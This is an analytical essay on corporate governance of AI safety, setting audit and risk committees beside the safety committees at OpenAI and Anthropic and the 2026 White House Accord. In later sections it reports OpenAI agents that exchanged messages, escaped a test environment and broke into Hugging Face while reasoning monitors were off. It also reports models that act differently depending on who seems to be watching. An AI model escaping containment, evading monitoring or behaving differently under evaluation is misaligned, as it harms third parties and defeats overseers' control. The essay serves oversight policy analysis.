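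Directors may hold many seats because they are good at the job. Research summarised by the Australian National University suggests that busy members can be more effective because they care about their professional reputation. These results are compatible if busy directors concentrate on the companies that matter most to their reputation and neglect the others. A frontier developer would probably get their attention, at least until another of their companies had a crisis.

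The finding on chairs and experts poses a problem for AI safety committees, because the few people qualified to lead one will receive many offers. The NYSE does not cap the number of audit committees a director may join. If a member serves on more than three, the board must determine that this doesn't impair the member's work and disclose that determination. An AI law could set a firmer limit for the chair of a safety committee than for the other members.

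### Risk committees at large banks

Congress has already required a separate committee for risks that audit committees might handle badly. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to make listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets set up risk committees, and a 2018 law raised the threshold to $50 billion. Each committee oversees risk management across the company and must include at least one person with experience identifying, assessing and managing risks at large, complex firms.

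Congress was stricter about expertise than it had been for audit committees in 2002, but less strict about independence, and it let the Federal Reserve decide how many directors had to be independent. The Federal Reserve's 2014 rule for the larger banks required only the chair to be independent, not every member.

That rule also required the committee to have no other duties, meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions. The bank had to appoint a chief risk officer, who reported to both the committee and the chief executive. Section 301 gives an audit committee no comparable link to a senior employee, though the outside auditor partly fills that role.

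Research on banks is mixed, as it is on audit committees. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured how strong banks' risk management was before the 2008 crisis, using an index that combined the chief risk officer's status and pay with the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Banks that scored higher had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during the crisis. But the banks chose their own arrangements, and cautious managers may have wanted both strong risk officers and safer loans.

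Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three co-authors compared banks that the Dodd-Frank Act forced to change their risk oversight with other banks. They found no evidence that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk, though new capital rules and stress tests arrived in the same years and may have hidden a small benefit. This is still the closest available test of a law requiring a specialist board committee, and it offers little support for mandatory AI safety committees.

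Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed in March 2023, but it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the board did not receive adequate information about the bank's risks from management and did not hold management accountable. A committee that depends on one executive for information can lose that information when the executive leaves, so an AI law should set a deadline for replacing the executive and give the committee direct access to the executive's staff.

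### Four places for AI risk

The four placements have different weaknesses at a frontier developer.

| Placement | Expertise | Time | Conflict of duties | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | Strong on accounts and controls, usually weak on AI | About ten hours of quarterly meetings for everything | Members may see safety mainly as a financial risk | Has a complaints channel and meets auditors, but not model testers |
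| Risk committee | Strong on managing risk, and can add an AI expert | Shared with cyber, legal and commercial risks | Must weigh public harm against the risk of falling behind competitors | Regular reports from a chief risk officer, if there is one |
| Safety committee | Can recruit specialists, though few exist | All its meetings | Fewest conflicts | Can deal directly with testers, but may hear late about budgets and strategy |
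| Full board | Mixed | Least for any one subject | The same directors approve growth plans, often with the chief executive in the room | Sees budgets and strategy, mostly through management |

Lack of expertise is the biggest obstacle to leaving AI safety with an ordinary board. In 2026, 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director, but only 5% of all their directors had such experience (EY, 2026). This would include experience of selling or using AI, which may be of little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

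The audit committee is still the right body to check some safety claims. If a developer tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, the claim may be material, and a false one could lead to a lawsuit. Audit committee members know how to ask who collected the evidence and whether anyone independent checked it, but they are less suited to deciding whether the tests were the right ones.

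A risk committee makes the most sense at a large group where AI is one of several serious risks, such as a bank that uses AI to approve loans. At a company whose main product is a frontier model, a risk committee would either spend most of its time on AI, which would effectively make it a safety committee, or give AI too little time.

### When a separate committee is worth its cost

Most companies that only use AI don't need a separate AI safety committee. A retailer can review its demand-forecasting software in an hour a quarter, and its existing committees already know the business the software affects. A separate committee would take up directors' time and give managers more reports to write.

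Suppose, as an invented example, that a frontier developer releases six important models a year and directors need four hours to examine the evidence on each. That is 24 hours a year, more than twice the time an average audit committee spends in its quarterly meetings. If the audit committee took this on, it would have to meet far more often, rush the safety work or neglect the accounts. The findings of Ashraf and colleagues suggest that neglecting the accounts is a real danger.

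The main objection to a separate committee is that it separates safety from budget and strategy. Long before anyone asks to release a model, executives make many of the decisions that determine how safe it is, including how many people will test it, how much computing power the testers get and when the company will promise it to customers. If the safety committee first sees a model two weeks before launch, a refusal would disrupt plans the rest of the board has already approved. The other directors might also pay less attention to safety because they think the committee is handling it.

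The danger this objection raises is real, but a board can reduce it without giving up the committee. The committee could review the testing budget and the release schedule before the full board votes on them. At least one member could also sit on whichever committee handles strategy or finance. In the 2024 survey, 82% of respondents said that directors from outside the audit committee could attend its meetings, and 81% said that all directors could see its papers. A safety committee could allow both, provided it also met the testers without executives present.

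The main drawback of a separate committee at a frontier developer is that it takes up the time of scarce experts. This is a reason to let a smaller developer combine safety with its risk committee, if that committee has the necessary expertise and receives reports directly from the testers. The bank evidence suggests that these reporting lines deserve more effort than the committee's name. A law could require a senior safety officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive, and whom the company cannot dismiss without the committee's consent.

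## The safety committees AI companies have now

OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees that oversee safety, and in September 2026 six technology companies pledged to have one. No statute required any of them to do so. The committees therefore indicate what companies will accept without a mandate, although much about how they work is not public.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

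1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
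4. An independent committee of the board oversees the first three layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer resembles section 301, because directors supervise the people who check management's work. But the signatories didn't define independence or give the committee the power to choose the outside auditor, so management could still pick the auditor and negotiate the fee, as executives commonly did with accountants before 2002. The Accord also leaves open what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, and companies don't have to publish the audits, according to the National Law Review.

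The Accord has no legal force or penalties, and no agency supervises compliance. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The closest parallel in the history of audit committees is the SEC's 1972 endorsement, which urged companies to set up committees but didn't penalize those that refused. The AI companies have gone a little further by making the promise themselves.

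### Whether the FTC could enforce the promises

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, might be able to enforce the Accord because the companies made their promises in public. The natural legal basis is the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that an independent committee oversaw its models and no such committee existed, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

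This argument works best for promises that an outsider can check, such as having a committee of directors. It is much harder to prove that internal controls were not "robust", and Cato asks who would decide what that word means. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, but many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not customers. Even if the FTC won, the usual first result would be an order to stop the deception, with fines only if the company later broke the order. A company could also avoid future liability by openly withdrawing its promise, whereas a listed company cannot opt out of section 301.

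Cato worries as much about abuse as about weak enforcement, because vague commitments give the government wide latitude to punish a company it dislikes. It cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. An administration could pursue one company for lacking a committee while overlooking others that lack one too. A statute that defined the committee's membership and duties would leave less room for selective enforcement and would also bind new developers that never signed the Accord.

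### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has disclosed the most. In its registration statement of 26 October, it named a safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz reads the statement as committing the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow its research unless the rest of the industry does. OpenAI already had a safety committee when it signed. Either company could name its existing committee as the fourth layer without changing anything else.

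It is unknown whether Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI has named a committee under the Accord. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could add AI safety to the duties of their existing audit committees. That would meet the wording of the Accord, but those committees are usually short of time and AI expertise.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could later include standards for board committees. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, so company lawyers may be wary of any joint rule that delays a release.

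### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee has the strongest powers of any publicly known. Those powers are set out in commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed in return not to object to its October 2025 restructuring. The commitments appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, in nearly the same terms, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

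The committee, which sits in OpenAI's non-profit foundation, can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company is also supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

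No audit committee has comparable power over a product. The power to approve a release differs from the power to stop one, because a model that needs approval stays inside the company until the committee acts, while a model the committee can only object to goes out unless it acts. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends.

Under OpenAI's published policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it didn't mention the power to halt releases, which the attorneys general had secured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, points this out.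 The committee does seem to review models before release, since its chair has referred in court to a "final review".

The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He can't sit on the commercial company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, the other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and a former general counsel of Sony. The memorandum sets no independence test for members other than the chair, and they can serve on both boards.

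In early September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter still sat on the commercial board. The other committee members therefore also had duties to the company, which would lose sales if they stopped a model, although both boards are supposed to put the mission first on safety questions. Later that month, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board. He is only a non-voting observer on the commercial board, so his appointment seems to meet a requirement that the foundation have a second director who is not on the commercial board by late October. It is unknown whether he has joined the committee.

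The memorandum also requires most of the commercial company's directors to be independent, but it lets the commercial board judge their independence. The New York Stock Exchange used much the same test in 1977 and later abandoned it. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The SEC's fee test would not necessarily exclude them from an audit committee either, because it covers money that a company pays its directors, not what the directors' companies spend on its products.

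OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The memorandum is much firmer than the Accord, but the text gives little guidance on what an "effective approval right" means, so a judge might have to decide.

### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

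Much less is known about Anthropic's committee. According to KSL, it had two members in October 2026, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Fan and Nguyen propose three members for an AI safety committee, and the stock exchanges generally require at least three on an audit committee. A two-member committee can deadlock when its members disagree, and if one resigns, a single director can be left in charge.

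Neither member is known as an expert in AI safety. Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, is a physician-scientist who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. That experience is relevant because drug companies have to decide whether trial results are good enough to put a product on the market. But they also have settled testing standards and a regulator that must approve their products, and Anthropic has neither. Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, was chief financial officer of Microsoft, so he would probably qualify as a financial expert on an audit committee.

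No public charter sets out the committee's powers, so it is unclear whether it can stop a release or only receives reports and advises the full board. Anthropic has previously said that its board is ultimately responsible for approving new frontier models. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about the prospectus, had seen no explicit requirement for the company to defer to its board on such decisions.

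The Long-Term Benefit Trust can shield committee members from the founders, but that protection is of little use if the committee has no right to see the evidence before a launch or to delay the launch.

### How the committees compare with section 301

The table sets the committees against the main features of the audit committee mandate. Expertise comes from the disclosure rule in section 407.

| Feature of the mandate | The Accord's committee | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's committee |
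|---|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Promised, but not defined | Required only of the chair, who may not sit on the commercial board | Neither member is an executive; any formal requirement is unknown |
| Control of the outside assessor | Receives its reports; no stated power to hire it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Complaints channel | Not mentioned | State law requires a channel that reaches directors; the committee's role is unknown | State law requires a channel that reaches directors; the committee's role is unknown |
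| Own advisers | Not mentioned | Unknown | Unknown |
| Funding | Not mentioned | The company must give the foundation reasonable resources; the committee's share is unknown | Unknown |
| Expertise | Not required | Chair is an AI researcher; any formal requirement is unknown | Experience in medicine, government and finance; any formal requirement is unknown |
| Legal penalty | None, though the FTC might act | California's attorney general can go to court | None specific to the committee, though investors could sue over false statements about it |

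For Google, Meta and SpaceX, every row is unknown as far as a safety committee is concerned.

OpenAI's committee has more power over products than section 301 gives audit committees, but it lacks many of the guarantees that would help it use that power. An audit committee hires the auditor, so it gets information from someone who doesn't owe their job to management. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's committee can hire anyone.

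Besides the anonymous channel that California requires, Anthropic publishes channels for reporting security vulnerabilities, but these may not suit an employee who thinks an executive is hiding test results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic wrote that it expected to share more about its whistleblowing policy soon. The important question for the committee is whether employees' concerns reach its members directly or only after managers have summarized them.

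Board oversight is uncommon in AI developers' written safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve developers, found oversight by a board-level risk committee at three of them. This count can miss committees that exist, since a company may not describe its board in its safety framework, and it can include committees that do very little. Still, a developer that wanted outsiders to rely on its committee would have good reason to mention it.

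Regulators could fill many of the gaps in the table without telling any company how to organize its board. In 2025 an SEC advisory committee recommended that listed companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to Crowell & Moring. The recommendation resembles the SEC's 1974 disclosure rule. Such a requirement would not apply to OpenAI while the company remains private, and names alone would not show whether a committee can hire experts or delay a release.

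### Who keeps the directors informed

The members of OpenAI's committee work part-time, and there is no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, was asked in court in 2026 whether the foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the commercial company does AI research and "ensures safety", and called the foundation a grantmaking organization. The company can reasonably do the research, but the directors need someone who can check its results for them.

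The foundation could probably get that help if it asked, so the directors may be partly to blame if the safety committee lacks staff. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. This is close to an audit committee's right to funding, but it belongs to the whole foundation board, most of whose members also run the commercial company.

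Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found a similar weakness lower in the company. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and the framework didn't protect the group's members from dismissal. The group could recommend doing nothing even if the testers thought a model was dangerous. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it depended on people he had chosen for its information. Caputo proposes that the board approve appointments to the group, that members be protected from removal, and that the group's budget not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into products.

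In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett proposes a team of internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They would assess whether the company's risk management works rather than test models themselves. For instance, they would check whether testers follow the procedures and whether anyone acts on the results. Schuett expects them to catch ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also cautions that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognize bad practices.

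The example of WorldCom's internal auditors is a good argument for an internal audit function, although the audit committee mandate doesn't cover one. The Accord's second layer comes close to Schuett's proposal, because an internal team checks the controls and the board committee receives its reports. But the signatories didn't say who may appoint or dismiss that team. If management can, the team may report only what it feels safe telling the committee.

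### What the committees did in 2026

The best evidence that a safety committee has changed anything is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the court transcript, he said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said management hadn't pushed back. Such delays are strong evidence that the oversight is more than ceremonial. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the names of the models and the lengths of the delays are not public, so the delays could have been anything from two days waiting for a missing report to two months waiting for a repair.

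A harder test came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There had been several warnings:

- In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
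- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

OpenAI later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. An internal auditor might have found this with a routine check. It is unknown whether anyone told the safety committee about the warnings before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

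None of the decisions before the attack was to release a model, so the committee's power to halt releases would not have applied. Its approval right might cover dangerous tests, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security". A statute that covered only release decisions would have the same gap. The first layer of the Accord is better designed here because it also covers training.

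In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September, it chose not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unknown whether OpenAI's committee ordered any of these actions, advised on them or heard about them afterwards, or whether Anthropic's committee has ever changed a decision.

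Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was costly, and OpenAI's committee may have helped deter the release even if it never voted. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to be cautious, including its reputation and the risk of new laws. The committee's records would help show how much it influenced the decision. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but the report doesn't have to include what the committee delayed or refused.

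## How approving a model release differs from overseeing financial reports

A safety committee that can halt a release, as OpenAI's can, has to judge kinds of evidence that audit committees never see. It has weaker standards and less experienced evaluators than an audit committee does. It may be unable to undo a mistake, and the mistake may hurt people who own no shares in the company.

### Agreed standards and disputed tests

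US accounting standards limit how much accountants can disagree. When a company records a sale in December, for example, the audit committee can ask whether the customer had control of the goods by then and was likely to pay, because the standards require both before a sale is recorded. No comparable standard defines how safe a model must be or which tests would show it. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there isn't even a standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. A committee could therefore learn that a model passed every test without knowing whether they were the right tests.

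AI auditors also lack an agreed standard of materiality. In accounting, an error is material if it is large enough to matter to investors, and auditors often start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no consensus on how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. If a developer somewhat improves a model's coding ability a week after the audit, nobody can say for certain whether the auditor's conclusion still holds.

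But accounting standards were also sparse when the SEC first recommended audit committees in 1940, and the standards and committees developed together. A company can also build standards from its own decisions. According to Gadinis, Microsoft's internal reviewers have handled more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and they reason from precedent. In one case, the company refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. A safety committee that recorded its reasons could also build up precedents, though they would be least useful for a model with abilities that no earlier model had.

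### An established profession and a young one

State boards license accountants, and a federal regulator inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI evaluators have no equivalent licensing or inspection system, and there are few of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to staff above all, because even a million documents can be useless.

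A ledger contains the same figures whoever opens it, but in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that AI models behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. The models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but the behaviour is harder to detect in newer models because their written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Tests by a developer's staff could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

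Dishonest managers also behave differently when a financial auditor is watching. After the McKesson & Robbins fraud, the accounting profession told auditors to observe stock counts and confirm debts directly with customers. Chiodo's equivalent is to sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use, when nothing suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. AI evaluators will probably develop better methods, as accountants did, but a committee that has to vote this year can't use them.

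### A finished year and a future risk

Whether a release is safe depends on what users will try, what attackers will discover and how the developer will change the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them.

Approving a model release and overseeing financial reports overlap, because both involve forecasts and evidence about the past. Accounts include forecasts, such as how many customers will never pay, and an auditor who seriously doubts that a company will survive the next year must say so. Much of the evidence for a release concerns the past, so an auditor can check whether testers ran the tests they reported, whether managers picked out the favourable results and whether staff followed the release procedure.

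In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman separates measuring what AI systems can do from deciding what to do about it. He is writing about government, but a board could divide the work the same way, with evaluators reporting on the tests and the model's abilities and directors deciding how much risk to accept. The directors' job would still be harder than an audit committee's. A bad forecast of unpaid bills usually shows up within a year or two, but a committee that underestimates the risk of a rare disaster may see nothing go wrong for a decade.

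### Restating an error and undoing a harm

A company that overstated its profits can publish corrected figures. An AI developer has no similar way to correct the harm after an agent disables a hospital's systems, and it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

However, a restatement only corrects the record and doesn't return the money investors lost. A release also doesn't have to be a single irreversible step. According to Gadinis, Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It widened access in July, after the federal government agreed.

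Staged release lets a committee make several smaller decisions, with new evidence before each one. A committee could accept moderate evidence for a trial with a few customers whose access the company can cut off, and require much stronger evidence before the company publishes a model for download. This is a good reply to the objection about irreversible harm, except where the first few users, or someone who steals the model, could do most of the damage.

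### Shareholders and everyone else

Misreporting mainly hurts investors, who also elect the directors. The people a model endangers have no vote.

A legislature can at least specify whose losses the committee must consider. Illinois did something close to this in SB 315, its AI safety law of July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as expert help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. A committee with this definition in its charter couldn't treat safety as merely a threat to the share price. But the definition doesn't change who elects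 the directors, so the public would still need a regulator who could enforce it.

### What the audit committee borrows

Three part-time directors can oversee the accounts of a huge company because they rely on other institutions for most of the work. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Investors can sue over false accounts, which gives companies and auditors a reason to listen when a committee objects. A safety committee would lack most of this support for several years.

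Gadinis proposes a written standard for frontier developers, with auditors to check compliance. His model is the international accounting standards board, which began in 1973 as a body run by the accounting profession. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed. In 2001 the board separated from the industry that funded it. Its members became full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

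Gadinis wants a private board because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the president dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies. Freedman, whose organisation Fathom backed one of California's new laws, favours accredited private testers for the same reason. The ruling also weakens the accounting precedent, because the SEC can dismiss members of the accounting oversight board at will and the president can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners. But a private AI board would still need the government's help, since international accounting standards matter because governments require them. By Gadinis's dates, it also took 28 years to turn the club that set those standards into an independent board.

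ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, with independent checks of compliance. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that standards can do harm when they multiply, conflict and fall behind the technology, and proposes a permanent board to keep revising them. This argument supports a board like Gadinis's more than a detailed list of tests written into a statute.

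States have started with the auditors. In September 2026 California passed two laws:

- **AB 1405** creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. The state can investigate auditors and remove them, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit.
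- **SB 813** gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating expert bodies that assess AI risks, and requires it to convene working groups on standards (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary.

Neither law makes a developer commission an audit, but Illinois requires one every year from January 2028. The auditor must be independent, know frontier AI safety, and report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and on its internal controls for compliance. The developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the state within 30 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. The law also requires auditors to be screened for conflicts of interest, according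 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under Illinois law, developers write their own safety frameworks and an auditor checks that they comply with the law, so a clean report wouldn't mean that a model is safe. The first audits may come a year before California's registry opens. They must follow what Levi and colleagues call "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed what those are for AI safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

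| What supports an audit committee | Nearest AI counterpart | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting standards | A private standards board or federal minimum standards | Proposed; California will convene working groups |
| Licensed auditors | California's registry | Due by January 2029 |
| A compulsory yearly audit | Illinois's compliance audit | Starts in January 2028 |
| Regular inspection of audit firms | An "auditor of auditors", proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* | No equivalent; California can investigate auditors it registers |
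| Investors' suits over false accounts | Investors' suits over false safety claims | Available, but not to people a model injures |

AI evaluation also lacks an equivalent of the compulsory fees that listed companies pay to fund the accounting oversight board and FASB. Because of those fees, no company can punish either body by withholding money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest on companies' own tests or on assessors they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord doesn't define who may assess a developer or what makes an assessor independent. Her firm sells such assessments, but the Accord does omit both definitions. Until a law settles these questions, the safety committee should choose the evaluators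 and agree on the scope of their work.

The committee would also need to know how far to trust an evaluator's report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What it could still miss | When possible, as estimated in January 2026 |
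|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

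Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level for all frontier AI and, in the near term, the second level for the most advanced developers. Even the top level would cost Anthropic less per year than an hour or two of its revenue, so the main constraints are time and qualified people.

### Sixty days between models

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, 60 days after Opus 5, according to Reuters. A committee with eight evenly spaced meetings a year meets about every 46 days, so roughly two-thirds of 60-day periods contain only one meeting.

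Suppose a committee is lucky enough to meet twice in those 60 days, on days 10 and 56. The other steps below are also invented, and in practice much of the training would probably start before the earlier model's release.

| Day | What happens | What the committee must decide | How it can decide in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training is under way | Limits on internal use, and criteria for release | Regular meeting |
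| 20 | Staff want to use an early version | Whether this is within the limits | Standing delegation to two members |
| 30 | Tests find stronger hacking abilities than expected | Whether testing and internal use may continue | Special meeting |
| 35 | Outside evaluators begin three weeks of work | Their scope and access | Standing delegation to the chair |
| 50 | Engineers change a safeguard that testers had defeated | Which tests to repeat | Standing delegation, with the evaluators' advice |
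| 56 | The evaluators report, but mostly on the old safeguard | What evidence is still missing | Regular meeting |
| 59 | The repeated tests finish | Whether to release the model | Special meeting |
| 60 | The company plans to launch | – | – |

Only two of the seven decisions fall at a regular meeting, and neither is the decision to release. If the committee had to wait for its next regular meeting, the launch would slip by about six weeks, and management would press the directors to approve the model on day 56 with incomplete evidence.

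Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit committee may let one or more of its independent members approve an auditor's services in advance, and those members must present their decisions at its next scheduled meeting. A safety committee could delegate in the same way within limits it had already set. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses handled 450 cases in the past year. For a committee that met eight times a year, that would be about 56 cases per meeting, so directors can't consider every one themselves. Only the full committee should make the final release decision or grant exceptions to its criteria and limits, but a member acting alone should be able to stop work.

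Three directors can easily arrange a special meeting by video, but finding time to read the evidence is harder. Outside directors are least effective where information is hard to get, and rushed meetings would make this worse. A law could give members a minimum number of days with the complete evidence and require them to meet promptly afterwards. The company couldn't release the model before they voted.

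A limited audit can fit into 60 days, but a moderate one takes months and might not finish before the next model is released. Even quarterly checks, like the retesting of AI agents in a new certification service that Desai describes, could miss the entire period when a model is the company's latest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the timing of checks to how fast things change, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance, separate reviews of releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of daily behaviour. A committee could use its regular meetings for governance, hold special meetings for releases and serious incidents, and have the monitoring team alert its chair.

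### The Hugging Face attack and harm before release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to OpenAI's incident report. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

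A committee that reviewed only releases would have had nothing to vote on before the attack. OpenAI's decision on 7 July to resume the tests after the server crash was the nearest equivalent to a release decision. It let the models act again before anyone had established what they were doing, and four days later they were attacking another company.

Wider authority would have achieved little if the committee had acted only at regular meetings. The first staff warning about the test, on 27 June, came 14 days before the attack began. A committee that meets every 46 days has about a 30% chance of holding a regular meeting in any 14-day period. A statute could instead require the company to pause a test after a serious incident, tell the committee's chair within a day, and get the chair's consent before resuming. False alarms would delay testing by some days, which is a small harm compared with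 an attack on another company.

Directors can't supervise every experiment, as developers may point out, but audit committees don't approve every payment either. They oversee the controls that apply to payments all year. A safety committee could similarly approve the rules for dangerous tests, including how the company isolates the models, who watches them and who can stop them. It could also have auditors check that staff follow the rules and keep the monitoring running.

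A committee limited to releases would therefore have a narrower job than the audit committee it is modeled on. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk has better wording for describing the committee's authority, because it covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment.
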